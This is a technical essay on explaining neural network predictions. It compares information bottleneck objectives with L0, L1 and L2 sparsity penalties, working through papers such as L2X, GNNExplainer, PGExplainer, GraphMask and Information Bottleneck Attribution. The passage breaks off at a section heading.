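# Explaining neural network predictions with the information bottleneck, and how this differs from sparsity penalties

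## What it means to explain a prediction by restricting the input

A neural network classifier normally returns a label or a probability without indicating which parts of the input it depended on. One family of explanation methods finds those parts by removing some of the input. If the prediction stays the same after most of the input is removed, the remainder was enough to produce it, and a person can inspect that remainder. The methods differ in how they measure what remains. Some count the parts, or add up how much of each part they keep. Others measure the remaining information, in the technical sense, and build on the information bottleneck, an idea published in 1999.

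*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for the right answer. One of them holds 2,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, averaging 774 tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a model labels this much shorter review positive: "The lead is great, the ending is thought provoking, the middle drags and the songs are forgettable." Most readers would point to the first two clauses as the reason. The model may have relied on something else, perhaps just the word "ending", if the training reviews that discuss endings tend to be favourable.

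DeYoung and colleagues call evidence plausible when people agree with it and faithful when the model relied on it. They proposed two rough tests of faithfulness but called the right measure an open question. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's probability for its label falls when the selected words are deleted. Sufficiency is how well the selected words alone support the label. Methods that restrict the input aim for sufficiency, since they search for a small selection that preserves the prediction, but that selection may not be comprehensive. If a review praises the film five times, one phrase of praise may be sufficient, and deleting it may change the prediction very little.

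### Masks, selectors and predictors

A mask is a set of numbers, one for each part of the input, that specify how much of that part to keep, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the four clauses of the review, the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0) keeps the first clause, halves the numbers that represent the second inside the network, and deletes the last two. The selector is the network or optimisation procedure that produces the mask, and the predictor is the network that makes the prediction from what the mask lets through. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses the terms "generator" and "encoder" for these, and *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses "explainer" and "approximator".

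A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained. The model's weights stay fixed while the selector trains, so the method cannot reduce its accuracy, which Bang and colleagues count as an advantage of their own post-hoc method. In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues also use a post-hoc selector, which picks a set number of features for each input, choosing those most informative about the model's output. In both methods, a second network learns to imitate the model from the selected features, so the predictions made from those features come from the second network and not from the model being explained. Other post-hoc methods put the mask inside the model. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (2021) does this for chest X-rays by mixing noise into one of the network's layers.

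A built-in explanation comes from a model trained together with its selector. Lei and colleagues trained a selector to pick words from beer reviews and a predictor to estimate the ratings from those words alone, using a single loss function for both. DeYoung and colleagues regard such explanations as faithful by construction, which is true in the narrow sense that the predictor received only the selected words, although the selector processed the whole review. Another limitation is that a built-in explanation describes the new model, so it doesn't help someone who needs to understand a model already in use. *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, a 2026 paper on image models that places bottlenecks on the attention layers, gives a reason to accept this limitation, since the analysis then takes place under the same conditions in which the model was trained.

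### Charging for size

Without a constraint, a selector could keep the entire input, so these methods either limit the mask or penalize some property of it. A size penalty applies to the mask itself and uses one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the nonzero entries, the L1 norm sums their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is usually squared to avoid the root. For the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0), L0 is 2, L1 is 1.5, and squared L2 is 1.25.

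The choice of penalty affects whether a selector keeps a few clauses whole or small parts of many. For a mask that keeps one clause whole, (1, 0, 0, 0), the L0, L1 and squared L2 penalties are all 1. For a mask that keeps half of each of two clauses, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), L0 is 2, L1 is still 1, and squared L2 is only 0.5. Squared L2 therefore favors masks that keep a little of everything, which make poor explanations. L0 is closest to what a person means by a short explanation, but it changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which trains a network by following small changes in its loss, cannot use it directly.

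None of these norms depends on what the parts contain. The penalty for including two clauses is the same whether the second adds information or repeats the first.

### Measuring information

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity A is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible values of A. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

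Mutual information, I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A, or H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. It is symmetric: A tells as much about B as B about A. A second way to write it, which the training methods need, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)].

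Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and sends the result down a wire. If the wire never changes the result, only two combinations of sent and received occur, heads–heads and tails–tails, each with probability 1/2. If sent and received were independent, each of these combinations would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the wire carries 1 bit. If the wire reverses the result half the time, all four combinations have probability 1/4, the same as under independence, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the wire carries no information. A wire that reverses the result 11% of the time carries almost exactly half a bit.

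Bang and colleagues use a film review to argue that an explanation's size differs from the amount of information it contains. They compare two explanations of a positive verdict, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking", and treat them as equally sparse. They say the first has higher mutual information with a review in which "great" occurs often, so a penalty on information would favour the second. This argument looks backwards. When a review keeps repeating "great", a second "great" adds little to the first, so the redundant pair transmits less information about the review and would incur a smaller penalty. If "great, thought provoking" is the better explanation, that is because it is more informative about the verdict. The example still supports the point that selections of equal size can differ in information.

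### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the recording, by orders of magnitude, so anyone who only wants the words can discard most of the sound. The older theory of lossy compression, rate distortion theory, could say how far a signal will compress for a given level of distortion, but somebody had to decide beforehand what counted as distortion. Tishby and colleagues let a second variable decide. Let X be the input, Y the thing one cares about, and Z a compressed version of X. The information bottleneck objective is to choose Z so as to maximise

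I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The first term increases as Z becomes more informative about Y. The second penalises all the information Z carries about X, and β (beta) sets the weight of that penalty. In the original paper, β multiplies the first term instead and the objective is minimised, which gives the same trade-off with β inverted. *TIB* (2026), an attribution method for models that combine several kinds of input, still starts from the objective as written here.

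Useful values of β lie between 0 and 1. When β is 0, Z may as well be a copy of X. Z carries information about Y only through X, so I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(X;Z). Once β reaches 1, therefore, the objective cannot exceed zero for any Z, and a Z that carries no information about X is already optimal.

In explanation, Y is the true label for a built-in method and the model's own output for a post-hoc one. In most uses of the bottleneck, Z is a vector of numbers that people can't interpret. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) makes Z readable by defining it as the input multiplied by an on/off mask, so the input can be compressed only by leaving parts out.

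### Two bounds that make it trainable

Tishby and colleagues gave an iterative algorithm for their objective, but it requires a finite set of inputs and a known joint distribution of X and Y. Neither condition holds for film reviews or photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each of the two terms in the objective with a bound that a neural network can compute from samples.

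The first term expands to

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)],

where E is an average over the data and p(y|z) is the true probability of the label given what got through. Computing p(y|z) would mean averaging over every input that could have produced z. Alemi and colleagues put the predictor's own estimate, q(y|z), in its place. The average of log p(y|z) minus the average of log q(y|z) is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the substitution can only lower the total:

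I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y|z)].

H(Y) does not depend on the mask, so it drops out of the optimisation. The remaining term, E[−log q(y|z)], is the cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training a classifier. So the first half of the bottleneck objective amounts to training the predictor to do well on the restricted input.

The wire that flips 11% of results shows how the bound can fall below the true information. A receiver who gives the received face a probability of 0.89 has a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, and the bound, 1 − 0.5, equals the true information. An overconfident receiver who gives it 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.74 bits, so the bound drops to 0.26 bits even though the wire still carries 0.5.

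The second term is

I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z|x)‖p(z))].

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of Z for one particular input, which the selector defines and can compute. The trouble is p(z), the distribution of Z over all inputs together. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a reference distribution p₀(z), a fixed distribution that does not depend on the input (papers often call it the prior). The new quantity splits exactly into two pieces:

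E[KL(p(z|x)‖p₀(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖p₀(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the information. The bound is exact only when the reference distribution matches p(z). Tishby and colleagues had already used this fact to prove that an older compression algorithm converges.

A poorly matched reference distribution can lead us to substantially overestimate the information transmitted. The clean wire delivers heads and tails equally often, so a reference distribution of half and half gives the correct value of 1 bit. A reference distribution that assigns heads a probability of 90% gives 1.74 bits. The same reference gives 0.74 bits for the wire that flips half its results, even though that wire transmits no information.

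Putting the two bounds together gives a loss to minimise, averaged over the training examples:

−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖p₀(z)).

The second term is the information penalty. A low penalty guarantees that little information got through, but a high one may only mean that the reference distribution was a bad fit. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), which describes a built-in method for diagnosis from recordings of brain activity, relies on this guarantee. Information about the recording cannot increase from one stage to the next, so the trained KL term caps how much of it can affect the prediction.

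Alemi and colleagues tested the loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a bottleneck of 256 numbers. Their aim was to improve accuracy and robustness, not to explain predictions. The error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. Results were best when β was between 0.001 and 0.01 and the information bound was between 10 and 100 bits. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the bottleneck carried less than the 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to distinguish ten digits.

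### Why the mask needs noise

The mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0) halves the numbers that represent "the ending is thought provoking". A predictor can recover the original numbers by doubling them. Without noise, lowering a mask value from 1 to 0.5, or even to 0.01, therefore reduces an L1 or L2 penalty without removing any information.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that if a network is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, and its inputs vary continuously, then the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Intuitively, a real number has infinitely many digits, and a smooth function with no flat stretches passes them all on. The theorem covers common activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps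 between layers) such as the sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. Plain ReLU and step functions have flat stretches, so the information may be finite, but it can stay constant over whole ranges of weights and change only in jumps.

Discrete inputs have the same problem with jumps. If a selector deterministically chooses which parts to keep, the input fixes the mask, so the mutual information between input and mask equals the mask's entropy. That entropy is 2 bits if the selector keeps one of four clauses, each equally often across the data, and 0 bits if it always keeps the first clause, even though that clause still gets through. A small change in the selector's weights doesn't affect the entropy unless it changes the mask for some input. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

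Adding continuous noise to the representation makes the information finite, as Amjad and Geiger note, and it also means that a fractional mask value reduces the information that gets through. If the signal and the noise are both Gaussian and the signal has three times the variance of the noise, exactly 1 bit gets through. A mask value of 0.5 halves the signal but not the noise, and only 0.40 bits get through. The predictor can't recover the lost information by doubling what it receives, because that doubles the noise too. The penalty on information has to stay in the training objective, because training will otherwise reduce the noise. Alemi and colleagues saw the noise in their bottleneck shrink towards zero as β, the weight on this penalty, did.

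Amjad and Geiger raised a further objection, which noise only partly answers. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabeling of a representation, so two representations can score the same even if one permits a decision by a simple threshold and the other needs an elaborate rule. They concluded that the reported successes of bottleneck training came from the noise, the decision rules and the substitute bounds, not from the principle itself, and suggested that penalties aimed directly at the desired properties may work better. For explanations, the cross-entropy bound partly answers this objection, because information that the actual predictor cannot decode does not improve the score. The objection applies more strongly to the information penalty, since nothing in the mathematics ensures that a person will find a selection with few bits short or clear.

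The claim that ordinary networks compress their inputs during training is separate and disputed. Saxe and colleagues argued in 2019 that the results behind it were specific to one set-up, as *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) recounts.

### Passing gradients through an on/off choice

Gaussian noise is easy to train through because the noisy value can be written as z = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a given draw of ε, z is a smooth function of the mean μ and the spread σ. An on/off mask has no such smooth form, because a small change in the probability of keeping a word usually leaves the sampled choice unchanged. Lei and colleagues sampled whole masks and made those with lower loss more probable. This method, the score-function estimator, gives gradient estimates that are correct on average but noisy.

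Two groups independently published an alternative in the same month: Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. For a single on/off choice it works as follows. Let α be the odds of keeping a part, so that α = 1 means even odds. Draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute s = log α + log U − log(1 − U). Keeping the part whenever s is positive gives exactly the intended odds, but the threshold blocks the gradient. The relaxation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve,

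m = 1/(1 + exp(−s/τ)),

where τ is a temperature. With even odds and U = 0.7, the mask value m is 0.70 at temperature 1 and 0.9998 at temperature 0.1. The mask value now changes smoothly with α, so gradients pass. To choose one part out of many, the same method adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each part and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Chen and colleagues selected several features by drawing several such samples and taking the largest value for each feature.

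The gradients are biased, however, because they are computed for the softened problem rather than the on/off one. Lower temperatures bring the two problems closer together but make the gradients noisier, and Jang and colleagues typically started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. With masks, a word scaled to 0.7 still passes its content to the predictor, so at a high temperature the predictor trains partly on words that a hard mask would have withheld. Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" variant, which uses the hard choice to compute the prediction and the smooth curve only to compute the gradient.

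## Explanations that penalise the size of what is kept

The main argument for penalising size is that people have to read the result. Chen and colleagues tested how much a short selection can convey by using their selector, L2X, to keep ten words from each of a set of film reviews that averaged 231 words. The model being explained gave the same label to the ten words as to the whole review about 91% of the time. In a test on 500 reviews, crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time, slightly above the 83.3% reported for people who read the full text. The workers found some selections neutral, and Chen and colleagues placed those reviews in neither class, so the 84.4% figure may leave out some hard cases. Still, people seem to have learned about as much about the verdict from the ten words as from the whole review.

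A count, such as "four of 49 image patches", is also easy to understand and compare. A measured number of bits is harder to interpret because it depends on the reference distribution, and a poorly matched distribution inflates it.

Some size-based methods also produce mask values of exactly zero. A part with a mask value of zero contributed nothing to the prediction, and anyone can check this by deleting the part and running the model again. A part with a mask value of 0.01 may still contribute, because a deep network can scale it back up, as Trelin and Procházka note in *Binary Stochastic Filtering* (2020).

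Removing part of an input means replacing it with something else, since most networks need an input of fixed shape. Common replacements include zeros, the average input, a draw from the training data and a blurred copy, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score input features. Sarpong and Commey argue that an explanation has meaning only relative to these choices, so studies should report them.

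### A fixed number of features

L2X has no size penalty. The user fixes k, the number of features to keep, which amounts to a hard limit on the L0 norm. The loss is

−E[Σ P(y|x) log g(y | m ⊙ x)],

where the sum runs over the labels, P(y|x) is the model's probability for label y, m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and g is the second network, which imitates the model. It is the cross-entropy bound on I(Z;Y) from the previous section, with the model's own output as Y. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) derives the same expression as a lower bound on a likelihood.

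*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this loss can be interpreted as mutual information only if the model outputs the true label probabilities given the whole input, and the imitating network outputs the true probabilities given the selected features. Otherwise the loss measures only how well one network can copy another from part of the input. Chen and colleagues' 91% figure avoids part of this problem because they fed the ten words to the original model.

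L2X sets removed features to zero. For text, it zeroes the entire vector that represents a removed word. Training uses soft, random masks, and the random draws can pick the same feature twice, so a mask may select fewer than k features. For the final explanation, L2X ranks the features by the selector's weights and keeps the top k, without any randomness.

Replacing removed features with zeros is a problem when zero is already a meaningful input value. Chen and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and divided each image into 49 patches. With only the best four patches, the network's label stayed the same in 95.8% of cases. But the background of these images is already zero, so the predictor receives the same input whether the selector keeps or removes a blank patch. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in the gap on its left side, and L2X has no direct way to present that gap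 as evidence.

A fixed k also assumes that every input needs an explanation of the same length. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give a counterexample from chemistry, where the groups of atoms that stop a molecule dissolving in water range from a single chlorine atom to a group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens. If k is too small for the large group, the explanation includes only part of it. If k is large enough, explanations that need only the chlorine atom also include irrelevant atoms. In their synthetic tests, Chen and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant features, which a user normally doesn't know.

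### Charging for the total mask

Much of the work on size penalties concerns graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. At each layer, a graph network updates the numbers that represent each node, using messages sent along the edges from its neighbours. An explanation is usually a subgraph made up of the few edges or nodes that were enough for the prediction.

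Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out to maximise the mutual information between the subgraph and the model's prediction while limiting the subgraph's size. The number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, so they optimise a soft mask instead. Each edge has an adjustable number, and a sigmoid function turns it into a mask value m between 0 and 1. In outline, the loss for one prediction y is

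−log P(y | A ⊙ m, X) + λ Σ m + η Σ h(m).

A is the table of which nodes are connected, X holds the node features, and λ and η are weights. Mask values are never negative, so Σ m is the L1 norm of the mask. The last term uses h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability m. It is 0.69 nats when m is 0.5, 0.33 when m is 0.9, and zero when m is 0 or 1, so penalising it pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. This entropy measures how close the mask values are to 0.5, not how much information about the graph gets through.

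A removed edge carries no message, which is a more natural form of absence than a black pixel. Node features have their own mask. Ying and colleagues replace a removed feature with a value drawn at random from the data rather than with zero, because a feature can matter to the prediction even when its value is close to zero. Replacing removed pixels in the same way would let a blank patch count as evidence in the handwritten 3.

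GNNExplainer's edge weights come from a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the method needs a threshold to produce a subgraph. For a prediction about one node, it uses the highest threshold that keeps the connected piece containing that node at size K or larger. Ying and colleagues set K to 10 on real data and to the true size on synthetic data. The final size therefore depends mostly on K, while the L1 penalty affects which edges rank highest.

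GNNExplainer also runs a new optimisation of 100 to 300 training passes for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead trains one selector, PGExplainer, on many predictions at once. PGExplainer scores each edge from the model's internal representations of the two nodes it joins, so explaining a new graph takes a single pass. In the paper's experiments, it was up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer. It samples its mask with the relaxed on/off choice from the previous section, and its main loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on the full graph and on the sampled one. Removed edges again carry no message, and the final explanation is a preset number of the top-ranked edges.

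Luo and colleagues add the same two penalties as GNNExplainer, but they write the size penalty as the L1 norm of the log-odds of keeping each edge. Taken literally, this would pull the keep probability of useless edges towards one half, where the log-odds are zero, instead of removing those edges. They also describe the term as penalising all edge weights, which suggests that they meant the sum of the mask values, as in GNNExplainer.

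Both groups tested their methods on synthetic graphs in which a planted pattern determines the label, for example a "house" of five nodes. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a random edge from the pattern ranks above a random edge from elsewhere. On graph classification, PGExplainer achieved a relative improvement in AUC of up to 24.7% over GNNExplainer. AUC depends only on the ranking, so these results are not evidence that the penalty finds explanations of the right size.

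The two groups also disagreed about what a correct explanation is. On a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring and the nitrogen groups attached to it. Ying and colleagues counted this as a success, but Luo and colleagues counted the ring as an error because carbon rings occur in molecules of both classes.

### Counting with on/off gates

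Random masks make the L0 norm usable in gradient descent, despite its jumps. Suppose the selector keeps part i with probability pᵢ and removes it otherwise, so that the mask value mᵢ is 1 or 0. The L0 norm is then the sum of the mask values, and the average value of mᵢ is pᵢ. Averages add up whether or not the choices are independent, so

E‖m‖₀ = Σ pᵢ.

If a selector keeps the four clauses of a short review with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it keeps 2 clauses on average. The sum changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients exist. Its derivative with respect to every pᵢ is 1. Raising a clause's keep probability by 0.1 therefore always adds 0.1 to the penalty, whatever the clause contains. (An information penalty on an on/off mask approaches a multiple of the same sum when the reference rate, the probability of keeping a part under the reference distribution, is close to zero.)

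For an on/off mask, L0, L1 and squared L2 all equal the number of parts kept, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. The choice between them matters only when mask values can be fractions.

Trelin and Procházka use this penalty to choose features for a whole dataset, with one set of keep probabilities for all inputs. They showed that in linear regression, the random mask adds a term proportional to p(1 − p) to the expected loss for each feature, on top of the size penalty. This term is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so it pushes keep probabilities toward 0 or 1, and the loss may not need a separate term like h(m). For deep networks, their evidence is experimental. On one dataset the method kept 56 of 617 features and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.02. On another it kept 6 of 64 and the score fell by 0.10. The method sets removed features to zero,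 and its final selection keeps the features whose keep probability exceeds 0.25.

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applies the L0 penalty to individual predictions. Its method, GraphMask, trains a small network across the whole dataset to predict, for every edge at every layer, whether the model can do without that edge's message. In outline, it solves

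minimise Σ P(m ≠ 0), subject to D ≤ ε,

where D is the divergence between the model's outputs with and without the mask and ε is the change that the user will tolerate. GraphMask replaces a removed message with a learned vector that is the same for all inputs. The explanation consists of the edges whose gates stay open, so nobody has to choose its size beforehand.

The relaxed on/off choice from the previous section gives values strictly between 0 and 1, so it never closes a gate completely. GraphMask uses a modified version, the hard-concrete distribution, which stretches the relaxed value to a slightly wider range, for example −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips it to between 0 and 1. With even odds and a temperature of 2/3, about 17% of draws are exactly 0 and another 17% are exactly 1. The expected L0 norm is now the sum of each gate's probability of being nonzero, and this gate contributes 0.83.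 The norm is still a smooth function of the odds, and it still does not account for what the message contains.

### Random filling with a size penalty

Adding noise to the removed parts does not by itself make a method an information bottleneck. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, call a set of pixels relevant if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when everything else becomes random. For an image x, a mask m and random values n, the classifier Φ receives

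z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ n,

and the method minimises

E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(z))²] + λ‖m‖₁.

The first term is the distortion, the average squared change in the score. The framework takes its name from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is a number of bits, but here the rate is the number of pixels kept, which the L1 norm approximates.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Suppose a pixel and the noise that replaces it are both Gaussian with the same variance. Raising the mask value from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the information kept about the pixel from 0.5 to 3.2 bits, but increases the L1 penalty only from 0.5 to 0.9. The L1 penalty also counts two neighbouring pixels in full even if they always have the same colour.

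Macdonald and colleagues also showed why a relaxation is necessary. Finding the smallest relevant set exactly is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. Even approximating the size of that set to within any useful factor is NP-hard. Their practical method therefore optimises fractional mask values, and estimates the distortion by passing the mean and variance of the noise through the network layer by layer. The resulting map ranks pixels by relevance, but a reader who wants a definite set of pixels still has to choose a cutoff.

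### A bottleneck objective with a deterministic selection

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, start from the information bottleneck objective itself: maximise I(Y;G′) − β I(G;G′), where G is a graph, Y its label and G′ the selected subgraph. Their method, IB-subgraph, is a built-in one. Yet Miao and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, group it with the sparsity methods and describe its constraint as an L2 regression that pushes selections to 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues' own loss has three terms:

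L_cls + α L_con + β L_MI.

L_cls is the ordinary prediction loss, L_con is a connectivity loss, and L_MI is an estimate of the information between the graph and the subgraph.

The L2 description of L_con is only partly right. The selector gives each node a probability of being in the subgraph. L_con computes what share of the connections from selected nodes lead to other selected nodes, and does the same for the removed nodes. It then measures how far these shares are from 1 using an L2-type norm, the square root of a sum of squares. This favours clear decisions, but the norm applies to a two-by-two table of connections, not to the mask.

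In a chain of six atoms, keeping the first three gives an L_con of 0.4, because only one bond crosses the boundary. The loss is 1 if every atom has a probability of one half of being kept, and 2 if every second atom is kept. Swapping the kept and removed atoms never changes the result, so keeping one end atom gives the same loss as keeping the other five. L_con therefore doesn't penalise size. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' test, in which the average share of atoms kept stayed between 47% and 50% as they raised α from 1 to 10.

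The L_MI term pushes the selector to remove atoms. When Yu and colleagues dropped it, the selector tended to return the whole graph. They estimate the information by training another network to tell true pairs of graph and subgraph from mismatched ones, so they don't have to choose a reference distribution for subgraphs. This gives a weaker guarantee than the KL penalty in the previous section, which is an upper bound on the information. For any given state of the estimating network, the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. If that network is poorly trained, L_MI can be low even when the subgraph keeps a lot of information about the graph.

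Miao and colleagues raise a different objection, that the selection is deterministic. The mutual information between an input and a deterministic selection is the selection's entropy, so the penalty becomes the entropy of the selected subgraphs across the dataset. There are fewer possible small subgraphs than large ones, so small selections have a lower maximum entropy. Miao and colleagues conclude that the penalty favours small selections.

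This is only a tendency, because a larger selection doesn't always have higher entropy. If every molecule contains the same six-carbon ring, a selection that is always the ring has zero entropy. A selection of a single atom that is equally often one of four elements has an entropy of 2 bits. In Yu and colleagues' results, IB-subgraph kept 95% of the atoms on average when the property was activity at a dopamine receptor, against 48% for stability in human liver tissue. They present this as an advantage, since the size adapts to the task. It also complicates their comparison with attention-based selections, which kept roughly half or two-thirds of the atoms. On the dopamine task, the predicted activity of IB-subgraph's selections differed from that of the full molecules by 0.06 on average, against 0.16 and 0.20 for the attention-based ones, but a subgraph with 95% of the atoms should resemble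 the full molecule.

The method also removes less information than the pictures of selected subgraphs suggest. The predictor receives a sum of the node representations, weighted by the probability that each node is in the subgraph, so a removed atom gets a weight near zero. But the method computes these representations from the whole graph. With the two-layer networks that Yu and colleagues used, a kept atom's representation includes information from atoms up to two bonds away, whether or not the selector kept them. The probabilities should have settled near 0 or 1 for the final explanation. If the selected atoms form several pieces, the evaluation uses the largest.

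In *Improving Subgraph Recognition With Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (2022), Yu, Cao and He report that Yu's earlier design suffers from unstable training and degenerate results. They replace it with a procedure that perturbs the graph before selecting from it.

### Choosing the weight and the size

The weight λ sets how much extra prediction loss is acceptable for keeping fewer parts, and theory gives little guidance on its value. Ying and colleagues used 0.005 for subgraph size in all their experiments, while Trelin and Procházka tuned theirs by hand for each dataset. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains networks that predict missing facts in large databases, shows that these penalties are still in use and that their weights still need adjusting, even within one study. Its experiments ran GNNExplainer with a size weight of 1 on three datasets and 4 on the fourth. For PGExplainer,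 the size weight was 2 and the entropy weight 4 on two datasets, while on the other two the size weight was 4 or 5 and the entropy weight 2. Implementations may scale their losses differently, so these weights can't be compared directly with 0.005. A user can try several weights, but real data rarely include a correct explanation to judge the results against.

Another problem with the L1 penalty is that it shrinks the mask values of the parts it keeps. Take a simplified case in which a part has mask value m and ideal value a, and the loss is ½(m − a)² + λm. The best mask value is a − λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, parts with ideal values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 get 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The most important part loses as much as the middle one, even though nothing suggests that less of it would be enough. An L0 penalty with the same weight gives 1, 0 and 0, because it adds a fixed amount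 to the loss for each part kept, whatever the part's mask value. This is the main reason to use random gates despite their added complexity.

Luo and colleagues suggest a budget, B, for cases in which the user knows roughly how long an explanation should be. The penalty is zero while the mask values add up to less than B, and above that it equals the excess. With B = 10, a total of 8 gives a penalty of zero and a total of 13 gives a penalty of 3. The penalty therefore doesn't shrink explanations that are under the limit, so their length can vary. They left this option out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair.

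GraphMask's constraint also removes the need to choose λ. Training puts a weight on the divergence D, raising the weight when D exceeds the tolerance ε and lowering it when D is below ε. The user still has to choose ε, but it is easier to judge how much the model's output may change in total than how much change to accept for each edge removed. The number of edges kept can also vary between inputs. Because all inputs share a single weight, the tolerance applies to the average divergence, and D may still exceed ε for a particular input.

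## Image heatmaps made by adding Gaussian noise

Macdonald and colleagues filled removed pixels with random values but still penalized the number of pixels kept. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used a similar filling but penalized information instead. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), explains one prediction of an image classifier with a heatmap that scores each region in bits. IBA adds noise to a hidden layer of the classifier and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. The predictions therefore come from the classifier itself rather than, as in L2X, from a second network that approximates it.

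### From a hidden layer to a heatmap

Schulz and colleagues worked with convolutional networks. Each layer turns the image into a grid of locations, with dozens to thousands of numbers at each location. Each number, or activation, measures how strongly one pattern appears near that location, and the activations for one pattern across all locations make up a channel. Later layers have coarser grids and respond to more complex patterns.

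The user first picks a layer. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, Schulz and colleagues chose one a little under halfway through. That layer has a 28 by 28 grid with 512 channels, or about 400,000 activations. A later layer would give a blurrier heatmap. Schulz and colleagues then ran a sample of images through the network to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations.

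For the image to be explained, IBA replaces every activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and λ is the mask value for that activation. When λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged. When λ is 0, the later layers receive pure noise, but noise of the size that they normally handle. The match is looser in between: at λ = 0.5, Z typically has half the variance of R.

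The loss is the cross-entropy for the label plus β times the information penalty. The penalty is the sum, over all activations, of the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and the reference distribution, which is the Gaussian from which the noise is drawn. This sum is very large, so Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of activations. At their preferred setting, β = 10/k, the weighted penalty is ten times the average KL divergence per activation. At β = 1000/k, the mask discards everything, and the probability of the correct class falls to zero.

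The mask values start at 0.993, so the noise has almost no effect at first. Each optimisation step runs ten copies of the image with different noise and updates the mask with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. The mask is finished after ten steps, or 100 runs of the classifier. Some layers skip over parts of their input, which would give the mask a grid pattern unrelated to the image. To prevent this, Schulz and colleagues blur the mask slightly at every step. To make the heatmap, they sum the estimated information over the channels at each location and stretch the result to the size of the image.

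In a second version, the Readout Bottleneck, a small network produces the mask. The classifier first processes the image without noise, and the small network computes the mask from the activations at several depths. The classifier then processes the image again with the noise applied. The small network trains on the whole training set of ImageNet, which contains photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and afterwards a new image needs no optimisation of its own. This makes the Readout version faster, but it scored lower than the per-image version on both of the paper's main benchmarks. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-image version.

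### The cost of one activation

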